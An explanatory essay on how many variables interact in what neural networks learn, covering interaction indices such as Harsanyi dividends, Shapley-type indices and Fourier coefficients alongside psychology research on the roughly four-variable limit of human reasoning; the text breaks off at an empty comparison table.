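# How many variables interact in what neural networks learn, and whether people could follow it

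## What an interaction is and what its order counts

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each look negative, but together they express praise. The output of a neural network that sorts film reviews into good and bad has to depend on the two words jointly, because adding up a separate score for each word cannot get this right. Statisticians call this joint dependence an interaction. Its order is the number of variables involved, so the interaction between "never" and "fails" has order two.

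A neural network's behavior comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks have learned, have to recover them afterwards. They would like to know how many variables usually act together in those rules. Experiments have found that people can relate about four variables at a time, so a person could follow any single piece of what the network has learned if the answer is two or three, but perhaps nobody could if it is twenty.

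### Two words, four measurements

The review sentence is the running example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for finding interactions in texts of up to about a thousand words. A model classifies the sentence as positive, but its score turns negative when the word "never" is replaced with a neutral stand-in. Replacing a piece of the input this way is called masking. The pieces that an experimenter keeps or masks are called players. The term comes from game theory, as does some of the mathematics.

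Players can also be things other than words. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to training examples, leaving some out and retraining the model, and to attention heads, the units inside a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another.

The experimenter also needs the output as a single number. For a review classifier this is commonly the raw score for "positive", before the model converts it into a probability. For a model that writes text, it can be a measure of how likely the original answer remains once part of the prompt is gone. The value function v(S) gives this number when only the players in the set S are kept. (Conventions differ even between closely related papers. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use S for the kept words, while Kang and colleagues use it for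 the masked ones.)

With two players there are four possible sets, and so four measurements. The values here are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy:

| Words kept (S) | Text that goes into the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Her acting (blank) (blank) to impress | +0.5 |
| "never" | Her acting never (blank) to impress | −0.5 |
| "fails" | Her acting (blank) fails to impress | −1.0 |
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | +2.0 |

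On its own, "never" lowers the score by 1.0 and "fails" lowers it by 1.5. An effect is additive if it stays the same whatever the other players do. If both effects were additive, the full sentence would score 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −2.0. It scores +2.0. The gap of 4.0 is the interaction:

v(both) − v("never") − v("fails") + v(neither) = 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 4.0

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) reaches the same kind of four-term expression by subtracting a variable's effect alone from its effect in context. Alone, "fails" lowers the score by 1.5. Next to "never", it raises the score by 2.5, so the difference is again 4.0. Starting from "never" also gives 4.0, so the quantity describes the pair rather than either word. If the effects were additive, the difference would be zero.

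The number measures how far the words depart from additivity, but it doesn't show how they work together. Oh points out that an interaction value can be the same when two inputs are present and either would have been enough as when both are needed and one is missing.

### Larger groups

For three players, we likewise subtract what the single players contribute and then what the pairs contribute, and whatever remains is an interaction of order three. In general, an interaction is a joint effect of several players on the output that is not the sum of the effects of smaller groups of them, and its order is the number of players in the group. The effect of one player alone has order one, even though nothing is interacting. Researchers calculate these effects in more than one way, chiefly with Harsanyi dividends and Fourier coefficients, and the two can divide the same output differently among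 the orders.

The review sentence also contains a three-way interaction. On a poster for the SPEX work, Kang and colleagues break the sentence into seven terms weighted by Fourier coefficients. "Never" and "fails" have negative weights alone and a weight of +0.70 as a pair, but the largest weight, +0.97, belongs to "never", "fails" and "impress" together. This is reasonable because replacing "impress" with "disappoint" would make the review negative.

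There is also a definition that does without masking. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, treat a set of variables as interacting in a function if nobody could write that function as a sum of terms each of which leaves out at least one member of the set. Their example is

x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

which contains an interaction between variables 1 and 2 and another among variables 2, 3 and 4. All four variables affect the result, yet there is no interaction of order four, because the formula splits at the plus sign.

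The two definitions part company on one point. Suppose a score is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Subtracting as above leaves nothing for any pair and everything for the triple. By the test of Tsang and colleagues the three pairs interact too, since an interaction of order three cannot exist on their definition without the pairs inside it. Somebody who counts interactions has to say which definition is in use. (In network science the labels can shift as well: *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) gives a link between two nodes order one, not two.)

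### The same model can have different orders

Order depends on what the experimenter treats as a player, so it is not a fixed property of a network like its number of layers. If "never fails" is one player, the interaction between the two words counts as part of that player's individual effect. If the players are whole sentences, the same is true of every interaction within a sentence. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, makes the general point for physics and ecology that the order someone attributes to a system depends on which variables the description includes. Order also depends on the scale of the output. The product of two positive quantities is an interaction, but its logarithm is a sum, which has no interaction.

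Order also depends on the inputs over which one measures it. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, define a pure interaction as variation in the output that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can. They warn that a product such as x₁x₂ is a pure interaction only when the two variables are uncorrelated and average zero. Suppose each variable is independently −1 or +1 with equal chance. Knowing one variable then doesn't help predict the product, so all of the variation is interaction. If the values are instead 9 and 11, the formula is the same, but adding a separate effect for each variable gives 80, 100 or 120, close to the true products of 81, 99 and 121. The interaction accounts for only about half a percent of the variance.

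### Order, number, circuit size and arity

Four different counts go by similar names in this literature, and a large value of one implies very little about the others.

The order of an interaction is separate from the number of interactions a model has. Lengerich and colleagues note that N variables allow "N choose k" possible interactions of order k. For a text of 100 words, that makes 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and more than 75 million groups of five. A model could give every pair of words its own weight and score a text by adding the weights of the pairs present. It would have up to 4,950 interactions, all of order two. Its output for any three words would be w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₂₃, with no extra term for the triple, and larger groups would have no extra term either. By contrast, a program that checks a 100-character password accepts only if every character is right, so it has a single interaction,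 of order 100.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behavior. Its size is the number of those parts, which need not track interaction order. For example, adding 100 numbers two at a time takes 99 adding units, but the total contains no interactions. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues use their method to find which combinations of inputs matter, and they treat the study of circuits as the next step, which is to find out how the model computes with those combinations.

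Relational arity is the number of items that one relation, or one step of a computation, links at once. The term comes from work on human reasoning, where Phillips, in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks*, uses it for the number of related arguments. "Bigger than" links two things, so it has arity two. Arity can be much lower than order. Suppose a lamp has eight switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any seven leaves the lamp as likely to be on as off, so the dependence has order eight. But a person can work out whether the lamp is on by going along the row and keeping track of whether the number of "up" switches so far is odd or even. Each step links the old tally, the next switch and the new tally, so it has arity three.

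*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in physics. In a small set of magnetic spins, the spins act on one another only in pairs, yet their joint statistics contain more dependence than all the pairs account for. A high order in a network's output therefore does not prove that any single step inside the network combines many variables.

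Arity is also the count closest to the one used in psychology. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measure a task's load by the number of variables a person must relate in its most demanding step, however many steps there are, so counting peas in a box takes many steps but little capacity. They count the outcome as a variable, so two causes that jointly determine a third quantity form a relation among three variables, although the interaction between the causes has order two. Any comparison between a limit measured in people and an order measured in a model has to account for this difference of one.

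### Reading knowledge out of a model

The distinction between many interactions and large ones matters most to people who hope to learn from a trained model. Tsang and colleagues mention doctors, who may want to compare the interactions in a risk model with those in the medical literature, and physicists looking for joint factors that point to a new particle. Butler, Kang and colleagues hope that lists of interactions from models in genomics and materials science will suggest testable hypotheses.

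For such purposes a model made of 4,950 pairs is tedious but workable. A doctor can take one entry, such as a certain drug together with poor kidney function, look at the four combinations of present and absent, and decide whether the entry makes medical sense. The doctor can set the other entries aside while doing this, because the model adds the entries together. An interaction among ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 combinations. One can hold seven of the variables fixed and study the other three, but the pattern found there may reverse as soon as one of the seven changes. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), a psychology paper, used interactions as test problems because people have to consider all the variables together. Some other relations among several things can be split into parts without losing information. Halford and colleagues point out that "a is larger than b and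 b is larger than c" is two comparisons, which people can check without holding all three items in mind.

A high-order interaction can still be easy to understand. The rule for the lamp has order eight, yet it fits in one short sentence. The running tally makes it easy by adding a variable that is neither one of the switches nor the output. Pérez-Reche describes the same device in physics, where an auxiliary variable can turn a many-part interaction into a set of pairwise ones. We have to look inside a neural network to find out whether a large interaction there has a similarly helpful intermediate variable. Low order doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a person who has checked all 4,950 pairs may still need a calculator to predict the score of a new text.

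### A question that measurements can answer

The question is then what share of a model's behavior depends on interactions of order five or more, since five is the first whole number above the rough human limit. A researcher first fixes the players, the value function and the range of inputs or maskings, then finds the best approximation of the output as a sum of terms that each involve at most four players. The share is the fraction of the output's variation that this approximation misses. If it is close to zero, every part that contributes much to the behavior involves few enough variables for a person to examine, though there may be many such parts. A large share means that some of what the model has learned cannot be broken into parts that small.

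Several kinds of study help answer the question. Experiments on people show where the threshold belongs and how sharp it is. Masking experiments measure which groups of players matter for one input, such as a review or photograph. Variance measurements average over a whole dataset, so they can give different results for the same model. Learning theory deals with which orders a network can learn from a realistic amount of data, and in what sequence it learns them during training. Circuit analysis examines the steps inside the network, so it is the method that would reveal a running tally like the lamp's.

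## How many interacting variables people can handle

Psychologists used to measure the limits of thought by counting the items a person can hold in memory, and in 1956 George Miller put that number at about seven. In 1998 Halford and colleagues argued that reasoning is limited instead by how many variables a person has to relate in the hardest step, which they called relational complexity. Someone who adds 79 and 86 in their head has to store a partial result, but storing a number is separate from combining it with others to reach a decision.

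### Relational complexity

A unary relation has one slot to fill, as in "the dog is big", and a binary relation such as "bigger than" has two. A love triangle, in which two people love a third, is ternary, and so is addition, which links two numbers to their sum. Proportion is quaternary because a/b = c/d links four terms, any three of which determine the fourth.

Halford and colleagues illustrate the increasing levels with the example of a person choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, it is a binary relation between money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when there is plenty of money, the relation is ternary. If hunger also makes the person extravagant, but only when they aren't really poor, then money, importance, hunger and restaurant form one quaternary relation. Its interaction order is three, since the restaurant is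 the outcome.

The theory also covers problems that contain no numbers. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is a grammatical English sentence. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. It has only nine words, so memory is not the main obstacle. The reader has to assign three nouns to five roles (the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two), and cannot settle any of the roles before reading the whole sentence.

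A problem can mention more variables than it really relates, so Halford and colleagues test whether its facts can be split into simpler lists and recovered by joining them. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve a person, a game and a place, but they can be split into a list of who plays what and a list of where each game happens. Joining the lists gives back exactly the same three facts, so the complexity is only binary. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list now has two places for soccer, and joining the lists yields the false statement that John played soccer at the school. Using two lists that share the person or the place instead of the game also fails, so the three variables have to stay together and the complexity is ternary.

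This is close to the test that Tsang and colleagues apply to functions, except that it joins lists instead of adding terms. The two tests can give different results. A rule that accepts a form only if all ten boxes are ticked has an interaction of order ten, but a person can check the boxes one by one, and Halford and colleagues note that joining conditions with "and" need not add to relational complexity.

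Halford and colleagues first based their figure of four on studies of memory and attention. Donald Broadbent had found that people recall items in groups of about three, and Fisher's study of visual scanning had found that people most often process four items at a time, with a range from three to five. Halford and colleagues reasoned that each item fills a slot much as a variable does, so people should manage about four variables at once, which they called a soft limit. Moving from items to variables is a large step, but later work has continued to link the two. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that memory and reasoning have related limits, and *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan's article on memory, puts the central store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. The limit also grows with age. According to *Genetic Basis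 of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things and most five-year-olds three, while young adults reach four.

### The bar-graph experiment

Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain directly tested the limit on interactions in *How many variables can humans process?*. This was hard because people break up large problems without being prompted. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article on the experiment, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as one step instead of keeping track of three ingredients. The experimenters needed problems that people could not simplify this way, so they chose statistical interactions in made-up data.

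The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. Each problem consisted of a bar graph on an everyday topic and an incomplete description of it. Participants had to complete the description to match the graph, then say how confident they were. The experimenters timed the answers.

One topic was cakes. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, and rate fresh carrot cake 7 and frozen carrot cake 3 (these numbers are invented). They prefer fresh cake by 1 point for chocolate and by 4 points for carrot. The two-way interaction is the 3-point difference between those preferences, and calculating it requires all four bars. If the graph also separates iced cakes from plain ones, each kind has its own two-way interaction, and the three-way interaction is the difference between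 them. With a fourth variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low in fat, the reader has to compare two three-way interactions.

Each variable had two values, so a two-way interaction took four bars, a three-way interaction eight and a four-way interaction sixteen. Adding variables to a graph thus gave people more bars to read as well as more variables to combine. To separate these effects, the experimenters compared a pair of two-way problems with one three-way problem, and a pair of three-way problems with one four-way problem. Both sides of each comparison had the same number of bars and about the same amount of text.

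Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and confidence also fell. On a five-way interaction, the participants did no better than chance. Some said afterwards that they had lost track or kept losing information. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." This suggests that the person could still look at the graph but had trouble putting the pieces together.

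Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, ran a similar task with 86 students in China and published the counts. Their main interest was in whether a warm-up exercise with analogies would help. The students knew little about interactions beforehand, but at each level they worked through an example and a practice problem with feedback. The graphs and descriptions stayed on the screen until they chose one of four answers. Each student then answered two test problems of each kind:

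| Each problem contained | Students with both right | One right | Neither right | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two two-way interactions | 75 | 8 | 3 | 24 seconds |
| one three-way interaction | 65 | 14 | 7 | 36 seconds |
| two three-way interactions | 63 | 18 | 5 | 52 seconds |
| one four-way interaction | 50 | 23 | 13 | 65 seconds |

The students got about 72 percent of the four-way problems right, while guessing would give 25 percent. Going from three variables to four made the task harder by about as much as going from two to three. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times higher for the paired two-way problems than for the three-way ones, and about 2.1 times higher for the paired three-way problems than for the four-way ones.

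So if performance drops sharply at some point, it does so between four and five variables. Du and Sun had no five-way condition, so the evidence for this drop comes from the 2005 experiment with 30 people. A five-way graph also needs 32 bars, twice as many as a four-way graph, and the extra material may account for some of the drop. I would not be surprised if a different layout or more practice moved people somewhat above chance at five. But given the results of both experiments, I doubt people could manage eight or ten.

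### Counting the outcome

The 1998 article and the 2005 experiment both give four variables as the limit, but they count different things. The 1998 article includes the outcome among the four, so its limit corresponds to a three-way interaction. Halford and colleagues supported this limit with an informal survey in which 30 academics and graduate students named the most complex interaction they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way. The 2005 experiment does not count the outcome, so its limit is a four-way interaction. Halford explained at the time that such a problem involves "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars", which he treated as four-dimensional.

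The experimental results are a safer basis for comparison with neural networks than either theoretical count, because the experimenters labeled their problems by interaction order. Most people can understand an interaction of order three. Many can also understand one of order four, though with difficulty. In the only test at order five, people did no better than guessing.

The task also resembles how researchers measure interactions in a model. The four bars for fresh and frozen cake correspond to the four scores for "never" and "fails", and the same subtraction gives the interaction. Memory span tests lack this resemblance, since a person can repeat seven digits without relating them to each other. The match is imperfect, though, because the participants had to describe an arbitrary pattern in invented data, while an interaction in a trained model may follow a simple rule, like the password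 check, that a person can verify in pieces.

### Learning rules from examples

In experiments on category learning, people have to discover a rule instead of reading it off a graph. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, such as color, shape and size. Learners sorted the objects into two groups of four, found out after each answer whether it was right, and continued until the sorting was correct. The experimenters counted the errors.

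There are only six ways to divide eight such objects into two equal groups, if we treat divisions as the same when they differ only by swapping features or their values. The table gives a rule for each. The percentages come from coding the two groups as +1 and −1 and calculating how much of the variation belongs to each interaction order. They are not from the 1961 work.

| Type | Objects in the first group | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
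|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | the black ones | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| II | black triangles and white squares | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| III | black ones if large, triangles if small | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| IV | those with at least two of: black, triangular, large | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| V | the black ones, but the white one among small squares | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| VI | those with an odd number of: black, triangular, large | 0% | 0% | 100% |

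People made the fewest errors on type I, then type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and type VI was the hardest. Among the three types that have a single order, difficulty rises with order. The mixed types fit this pattern less well. Types III and IV have an average order of 1.5, but people found them harder than type II, which has an order of 2. This is probably because a learner can ignore size in type II, whereas types III and IV require all three features. Difficulty depends on how many variables a person has to attend to as well as how strongly those variables interact.

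Jacob Feldman developed a more general measure in *An Algebra of Human Concept Learning* (2006). He breaks a category down into the simplest regularities that its members obey. For example, "every member is black" concerns one feature, and "if it is black, it is large" concerns two. Counting the regularities of each size gives a spectrum, and a weighted average of the spectrum measures the category's complexity. People tend to learn a category more easily when simple regularities can describe it. Feldman's regularities are logical conditions that hold together, not numerical terms that add up, so his spectrum for a category can differ from the percentages in the table.

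Sorting objects correctly in a category-learning task doesn't prove that someone has grasped a three-way interaction. Type VI has only eight objects, so a person can memorize where each one goes without ever noticing the odd-number rule. The bar-graph task is a better test of understanding because the participant has to choose a description of the pattern.

### Familiar units, training and displays

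The limit applies to units that a person treats as single things, and one unit can combine several variables. Halford and colleagues use the example of velocity. Distance, time and velocity form a relation among three variables, but a driver reads velocity from a dial as one number. A physicist can then use velocity to define acceleration, treat acceleration as one unit, and combine it with mass to get force, without relating more than four things at a time. Learning such units is a large part of what experts gain from experience. The "poor kidney function" that a doctor looks for in a risk model is one of these units, since laboratories commonly estimate kidney function from a blood measurement and the patient's age and sex.

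Combining variables into one unit hides how they relate. The dial doesn't show how velocity would change if the distance grew and the time shrank, and anyone who wants to know has to go back to the three variables. People also can't form these units at will, because doing so takes repeated experience of the same elements going together. A doctor may have a unit for a familiar syndrome but wouldn't have one for an interaction that a network has discovered and medicine has not, so expertise helps least with the interactions that would be most informative.

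The 2005 participants had plenty of experience with statistics and still failed at five-way interactions, while the students in Du and Sun's study had very little and did well at four-way ones after brief training. The two groups saw different materials, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that a background in statistics raises the limit much. The analogy exercise had a small effect. Students who had to complete analogies between distant subjects, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food, solved the four-way problems in about 60 seconds, compared with 70 for students who only judged finished analogies, but they were not significantly more accurate.

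The way an interaction is displayed can matter even well below the limit. Ali, at the University of Huddersfield, recorded people thinking aloud as they tried to understand six three-variable graphs. A significant proportion of those who saw line graphs misread them or could not interpret them at all, but these errors did not occur with bar graphs. The prominent lines seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the relationship. Users may therefore not understand a pairwise interaction from a model, even though two variables is below the limit of four.

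*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* objects that relational complexity is not the only source of mental effort, since a task may also require people to remember unrelated facts for later use. A doctor comparing three risk factors while remembering a patient's history may have less capacity for the comparison than participants in a quiet experiment.

Halford and colleagues exclude vision and similar automatic processes from the four-variable limit. A person recognizes a face from many points of light without deliberately relating them, and cannot explain how. The human brain evidently computes with more than four variables at once. The limit applies to explicit reasoning, which is what a person would use to follow an account of a network.

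### Working through an interaction on paper

People can still calculate a large interaction in small steps. For the five-way graph, a person could pair off the 32 bars and write down the 16 differences, then pair those off to get 8, and so on down to 1. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving two numbers and their difference. The final difference is the exact size of the interaction, which the participants in 2005 could not describe better than chance.

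The person would know how large the interaction is and could check that somebody else had calculated it correctly. They might still need to return to the table to say how the preference for fresh cake depends on the other four variables, or to predict what happens when two of them change. Software makes such questions quick to answer one at a time, but it doesn't give the user a view of the whole pattern that would help them judge whether it makes sense or decide which question to ask next.

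Halford and colleagues use the term "segmentation" for dividing a task into small successive steps. It works well once somebody has found the steps. They borrow an example from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly hard to work out in their heads. On paper, if today is t, the day before yesterday is t − 2 and five days after that is t + 3. Since t + 3 is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but planning the steps is hard, because the planner has to see how the parts of the puzzle fit together before separating them.

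People who can't divide a problem into parts, or combine its variables into a familiar unit, tend to work on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare them to an analyst who runs an experiment with three factors but examines only two at a time, and so recovers most of the pattern but misses the three-way interaction. Halford warned in 2005 that workers under time pressure may do the same and make a wrong decision. Someone studying a complicated model could also make this mistake, and with some confidence, because the simplified account would be right for most inputs.

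Teaching can get around the planning problem. Most people learn multi-digit addition from someone else and then carry it out reliably, one column at a time. People could also be taught to follow a large interaction in a network step by step, but whoever has to find the steps works under the same limit as everyone else.

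## How interaction indices are calculated

Finding the interaction between "never" and "fails" took four measurements and one subtraction. With three or more players, the output can depend on many overlapping groups, and researchers have several rules, called interaction indices, for dividing it among them. Two indices can attribute the same output to interactions of different orders, so anyone comparing a model with human limits needs to know which index was used.

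Three small value functions make the differences easy to see. Each has three players and an output of 0 or 1:

- AND is 1 only when all three players remain, like a password check with three characters.
- OR is 1 when at least one player remains.
- XOR is 1 when an odd number of players remain, like the lamp but with three switches instead of eight.

All three are 0 when the experimenter masks everything and 1 when the experimenter masks nothing. They differ only in between.

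### Harsanyi dividends

The most direct rule repeats the subtraction for larger and larger groups. A single player's dividend is the output when only that player is unmasked, minus v(∅), the output with everything masked. A larger set's dividend is the output when only that set is unmasked, minus v(∅) and the dividends of all the smaller nonempty sets inside it. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity for cooperative games in 1963, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to neural networks.

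For a pair, this gives the same four-term subtraction as for "never" and "fails". For a triple, the dividend in terms of measured outputs is:

I(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(1,2) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

The signs alternate because the groups overlap. Player 1's own effect occurs once in v(1,2,3), but subtracting v(1,2) and v(1,3) removes it twice, so the formula adds v(1) back. Mathematicians call this inclusion and exclusion, and it works for a set S of any size:

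I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every set T inside S

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the sets inside S include S itself and the empty set. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls the same quantity the Möbius transform.

Since each dividend is what remains after subtracting the smaller ones, adding them all back returns the output:

v(S) = Σ I(T), summed over every set T inside S

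With n players there are 2ⁿ possible maskings, and the equation is exact for all of them. It would be just as exact for a table of random numbers, so its exactness isn't evidence that a network works by checking for groups of inputs. It would be better evidence if nearly all of a trained network's dividends were close to zero, which only experiments can show.

The three examples have these dividends:

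| | Each single player | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | −2 | 4 |

AND has one nonzero dividend, at order three. In OR, any player alone brings the output to 1 and a second adds nothing, so each pair has a dividend of −1 to cancel the double counting. In XOR, two players together give 0, but their single dividends sum to 2, so each pair has a dividend of −2. The dividends of the three singles and three pairs total −3, so the triple needs a dividend of 4 to bring the output to 1.

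High-order dividends can be much larger than the output. In XOR, the largest dividend doubles in size with each added player, so with ten players it is −512, although the output is always 0 or 1. High-order dividends also amplify noise. Ren and colleagues point out that a dividend of order k combines 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output contains an independent random error, the variance of the dividend's error is 2ᵏ times as large. At order ten, the dividend's error is typically 32 times as large as the error in one output. Small irregularities in a model can therefore look like strong high-order interactions.

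### From dividends to single scores

Ten players already have more than a thousand dividends, so most users want a shorter list. The shortest has one number per player. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, splits every dividend equally among its members:

Shapley value of player i = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains i

We can also get the same number by adding the players one at a time in random order, crediting each with the change in output when it joins, and averaging over all orders. The dividend of S goes to the member of S that joins last, and each member is equally likely to be last, so on average they share it equally.

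*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists the four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies. Linearity means that when two value functions are added, their scores add too. Symmetry means that interchangeable players get equal scores. The dummy axiom means that a player that never changes the output gets a score of zero. Efficiency means that the scores sum to the change in output between masking everything and masking nothing.

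For AND, OR and XOR, the Shapley value of every player is 1/3, because the players are interchangeable and the output rises by 1 under each rule. Scores for single players therefore can't distinguish these very different rules, which is one reason to calculate scores for groups.

### Averaging an interaction over contexts

A group's interaction can depend on which other players are present. In XOR, the four-term subtraction for players 1 and 2 gives −2 if the experimenter masks player 3 and +2 if player 3 remains. A dividend uses only the first value, because it is calculated with everyone outside the group masked. Two older indices, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens set out for groups of any size in 1999, average the interaction over the possible sets of other players.

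The Shapley interaction index treats the group S as one fused player and adds everyone in random order. It applies the alternating sum for S to whatever players have arrived before the group, then averages over the orders. The dividend of a larger set T counts toward S only if the rest of T is already there. This happens when the fused player comes last among |T| − |S| + 1 players, so its probability is 1 in that number:

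Shapley interaction of S = Σ I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over every T that contains S

The Banzhaf interaction keeps or masks each outside player by a coin toss instead. The chance that the rest of T is present is then one half for each missing member:

Banzhaf interaction of S = Σ I(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|), summed over every T that contains S

Neither index has a built-in maximum order. Computing scores for triples doesn't change the scores for pairs, but each set's score includes part of the dividends of the larger sets that contain it. For example, three-player AND has one dividend, which gives each pair a Shapley interaction of 1/2 and each single player a score of 1/3. For three-player XOR, a pair's interactions in different contexts cancel, so every pair gets 0.

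Neither index satisfies efficiency, which requires all the scores to add up to the whole change in output. Shapley values for single players already add up to that change before any group scores are included. Banzhaf scores for single players need not add up to it, and for a three-input AND they total only 3/4. Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a recursive axiom together single out these indices. The recursive axiom sets the interaction between players i and j equal to i's score when j is always present, minus i's score when j is always absent. Repeating this step gives the scores for larger groups. The result is the Shapley interaction index if the single-player scores are Shapley values, and the Banzhaf interaction index if they are Banzhaf values.

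### Indices with a maximum order

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted scores for groups of up to k players that sum to the change in output, as Shapley values do. Their Shapley-Taylor index gives each group of fewer than k players only its own dividend. Each group of exactly k players gets its own dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it, with each larger set's dividend split equally among its groups of k. If k is 2, the single dividend of a three-input AND is split among the three pairs, 1/3 each.

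The "Taylor" in the Shapley-Taylor index refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by a few terms and a remainder. In the index, the remainder goes to the groups of size k, the maximum size. When variables are added in a random order, the dividend of a set larger than k goes to the last k of its members to arrive. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the scores would still sum correctly if some orders were more likely than others, so efficiency alone doesn't determine the index. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that only one index satisfies the four Shapley axioms and an added "interaction distribution" axiom. Under this axiom, when the output depends only on whether a certain set is complete, smaller groups within that set score zero unless they have size k.

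Tsai and colleagues instead require that when part of the input is masked, the scores of the remaining groups should still add up to roughly the model's output for that masking. Faith-Shap therefore uses weighted least squares to find the formula with terms up to order k that best fits the outputs for all maskings. Its weights force an exact match when everything or nothing is masked. Dividends above order k affect the scores at every order up to k, sometimes with a negative sign. Faith-Shap is the only index derived from such a fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

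Faith-Banzhaf is the version that gives every masking equal weight. It satisfies a condition called 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. For single scores, 2-efficiency requires that when two players merge into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of the two original scores.

With a maximum order of two, the indices give these scores for each single player and each pair:

| | AND: single, pair | OR: single, pair | XOR: single, pair |
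|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, −1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, −1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 1, −2/3 | 1, −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 5/6, −1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Shapley-Taylor gives OR and XOR identical scores, although the two functions have different outputs whenever exactly two players remain. Their dividends differ at orders two and three, but the differences cancel when the index distributes the third-order dividend among the pairs.

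### Fourier coefficients

Dividends describe an output in terms of groups being complete. The Fourier transform uses parity instead, meaning whether the number of remaining players in a group is even or odd. For each group T, the parity pattern is +1 when an even number of its members remain and −1 when an odd number do. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average, over all 2ⁿ maskings, of the output times this pattern:

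F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over every set S of kept players

where |S∩T| is the number of members of T that remain. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives back v(S) exactly, as the dividends do.

For AND, only one of the eight maskings has a nonzero output, so the averages that give the eight coefficients are all either +1/8 or −1/8. The coefficient for the empty set is the average output. For XOR, the average output is 1/2, the coefficient for all three players together is −1/2, and the other six coefficients are zero. For OR, the average output is 7/8 and the other seven coefficients are −1/8.

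Butler and colleagues give the formula that turns Fourier coefficients into dividends, and the reverse follows from it:

I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S), summed over every S that contains T

F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ I(S) / 2^|S|, summed over every S that contains T

XOR makes a quick check. Its coefficient of −1/2, multiplied by −2, 4 and −8, gives dividends of 1, −2 and 4.

The Banzhaf interaction of T is (−2)^|T| F(T), so it contains the same information as F(T) on a scale that doubles with each order. (The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* prints −2F(T), which is right only for single players.) Faith-Banzhaf drops all the Fourier coefficients above the maximum order and converts the rest to dividends.

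If the experimenter keeps or masks each player by a coin toss, different parity patterns are uncorrelated. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's. Unlike dividends, the coefficients therefore give each order a definite share of the variance.

### Order depends on the basis

A basis is a set of elementary patterns from which one can build any value function. Dividends use AND patterns, which are 1 when a whole group is present, and Fourier coefficients use parity patterns. A third basis uses OR patterns, which are 1 when at least one member of a group is present. The number of terms in each example, not counting the constant, depends on the choice:

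| | AND patterns (dividends) | OR patterns | Parity patterns (Fourier) |
|---|---|---|---|
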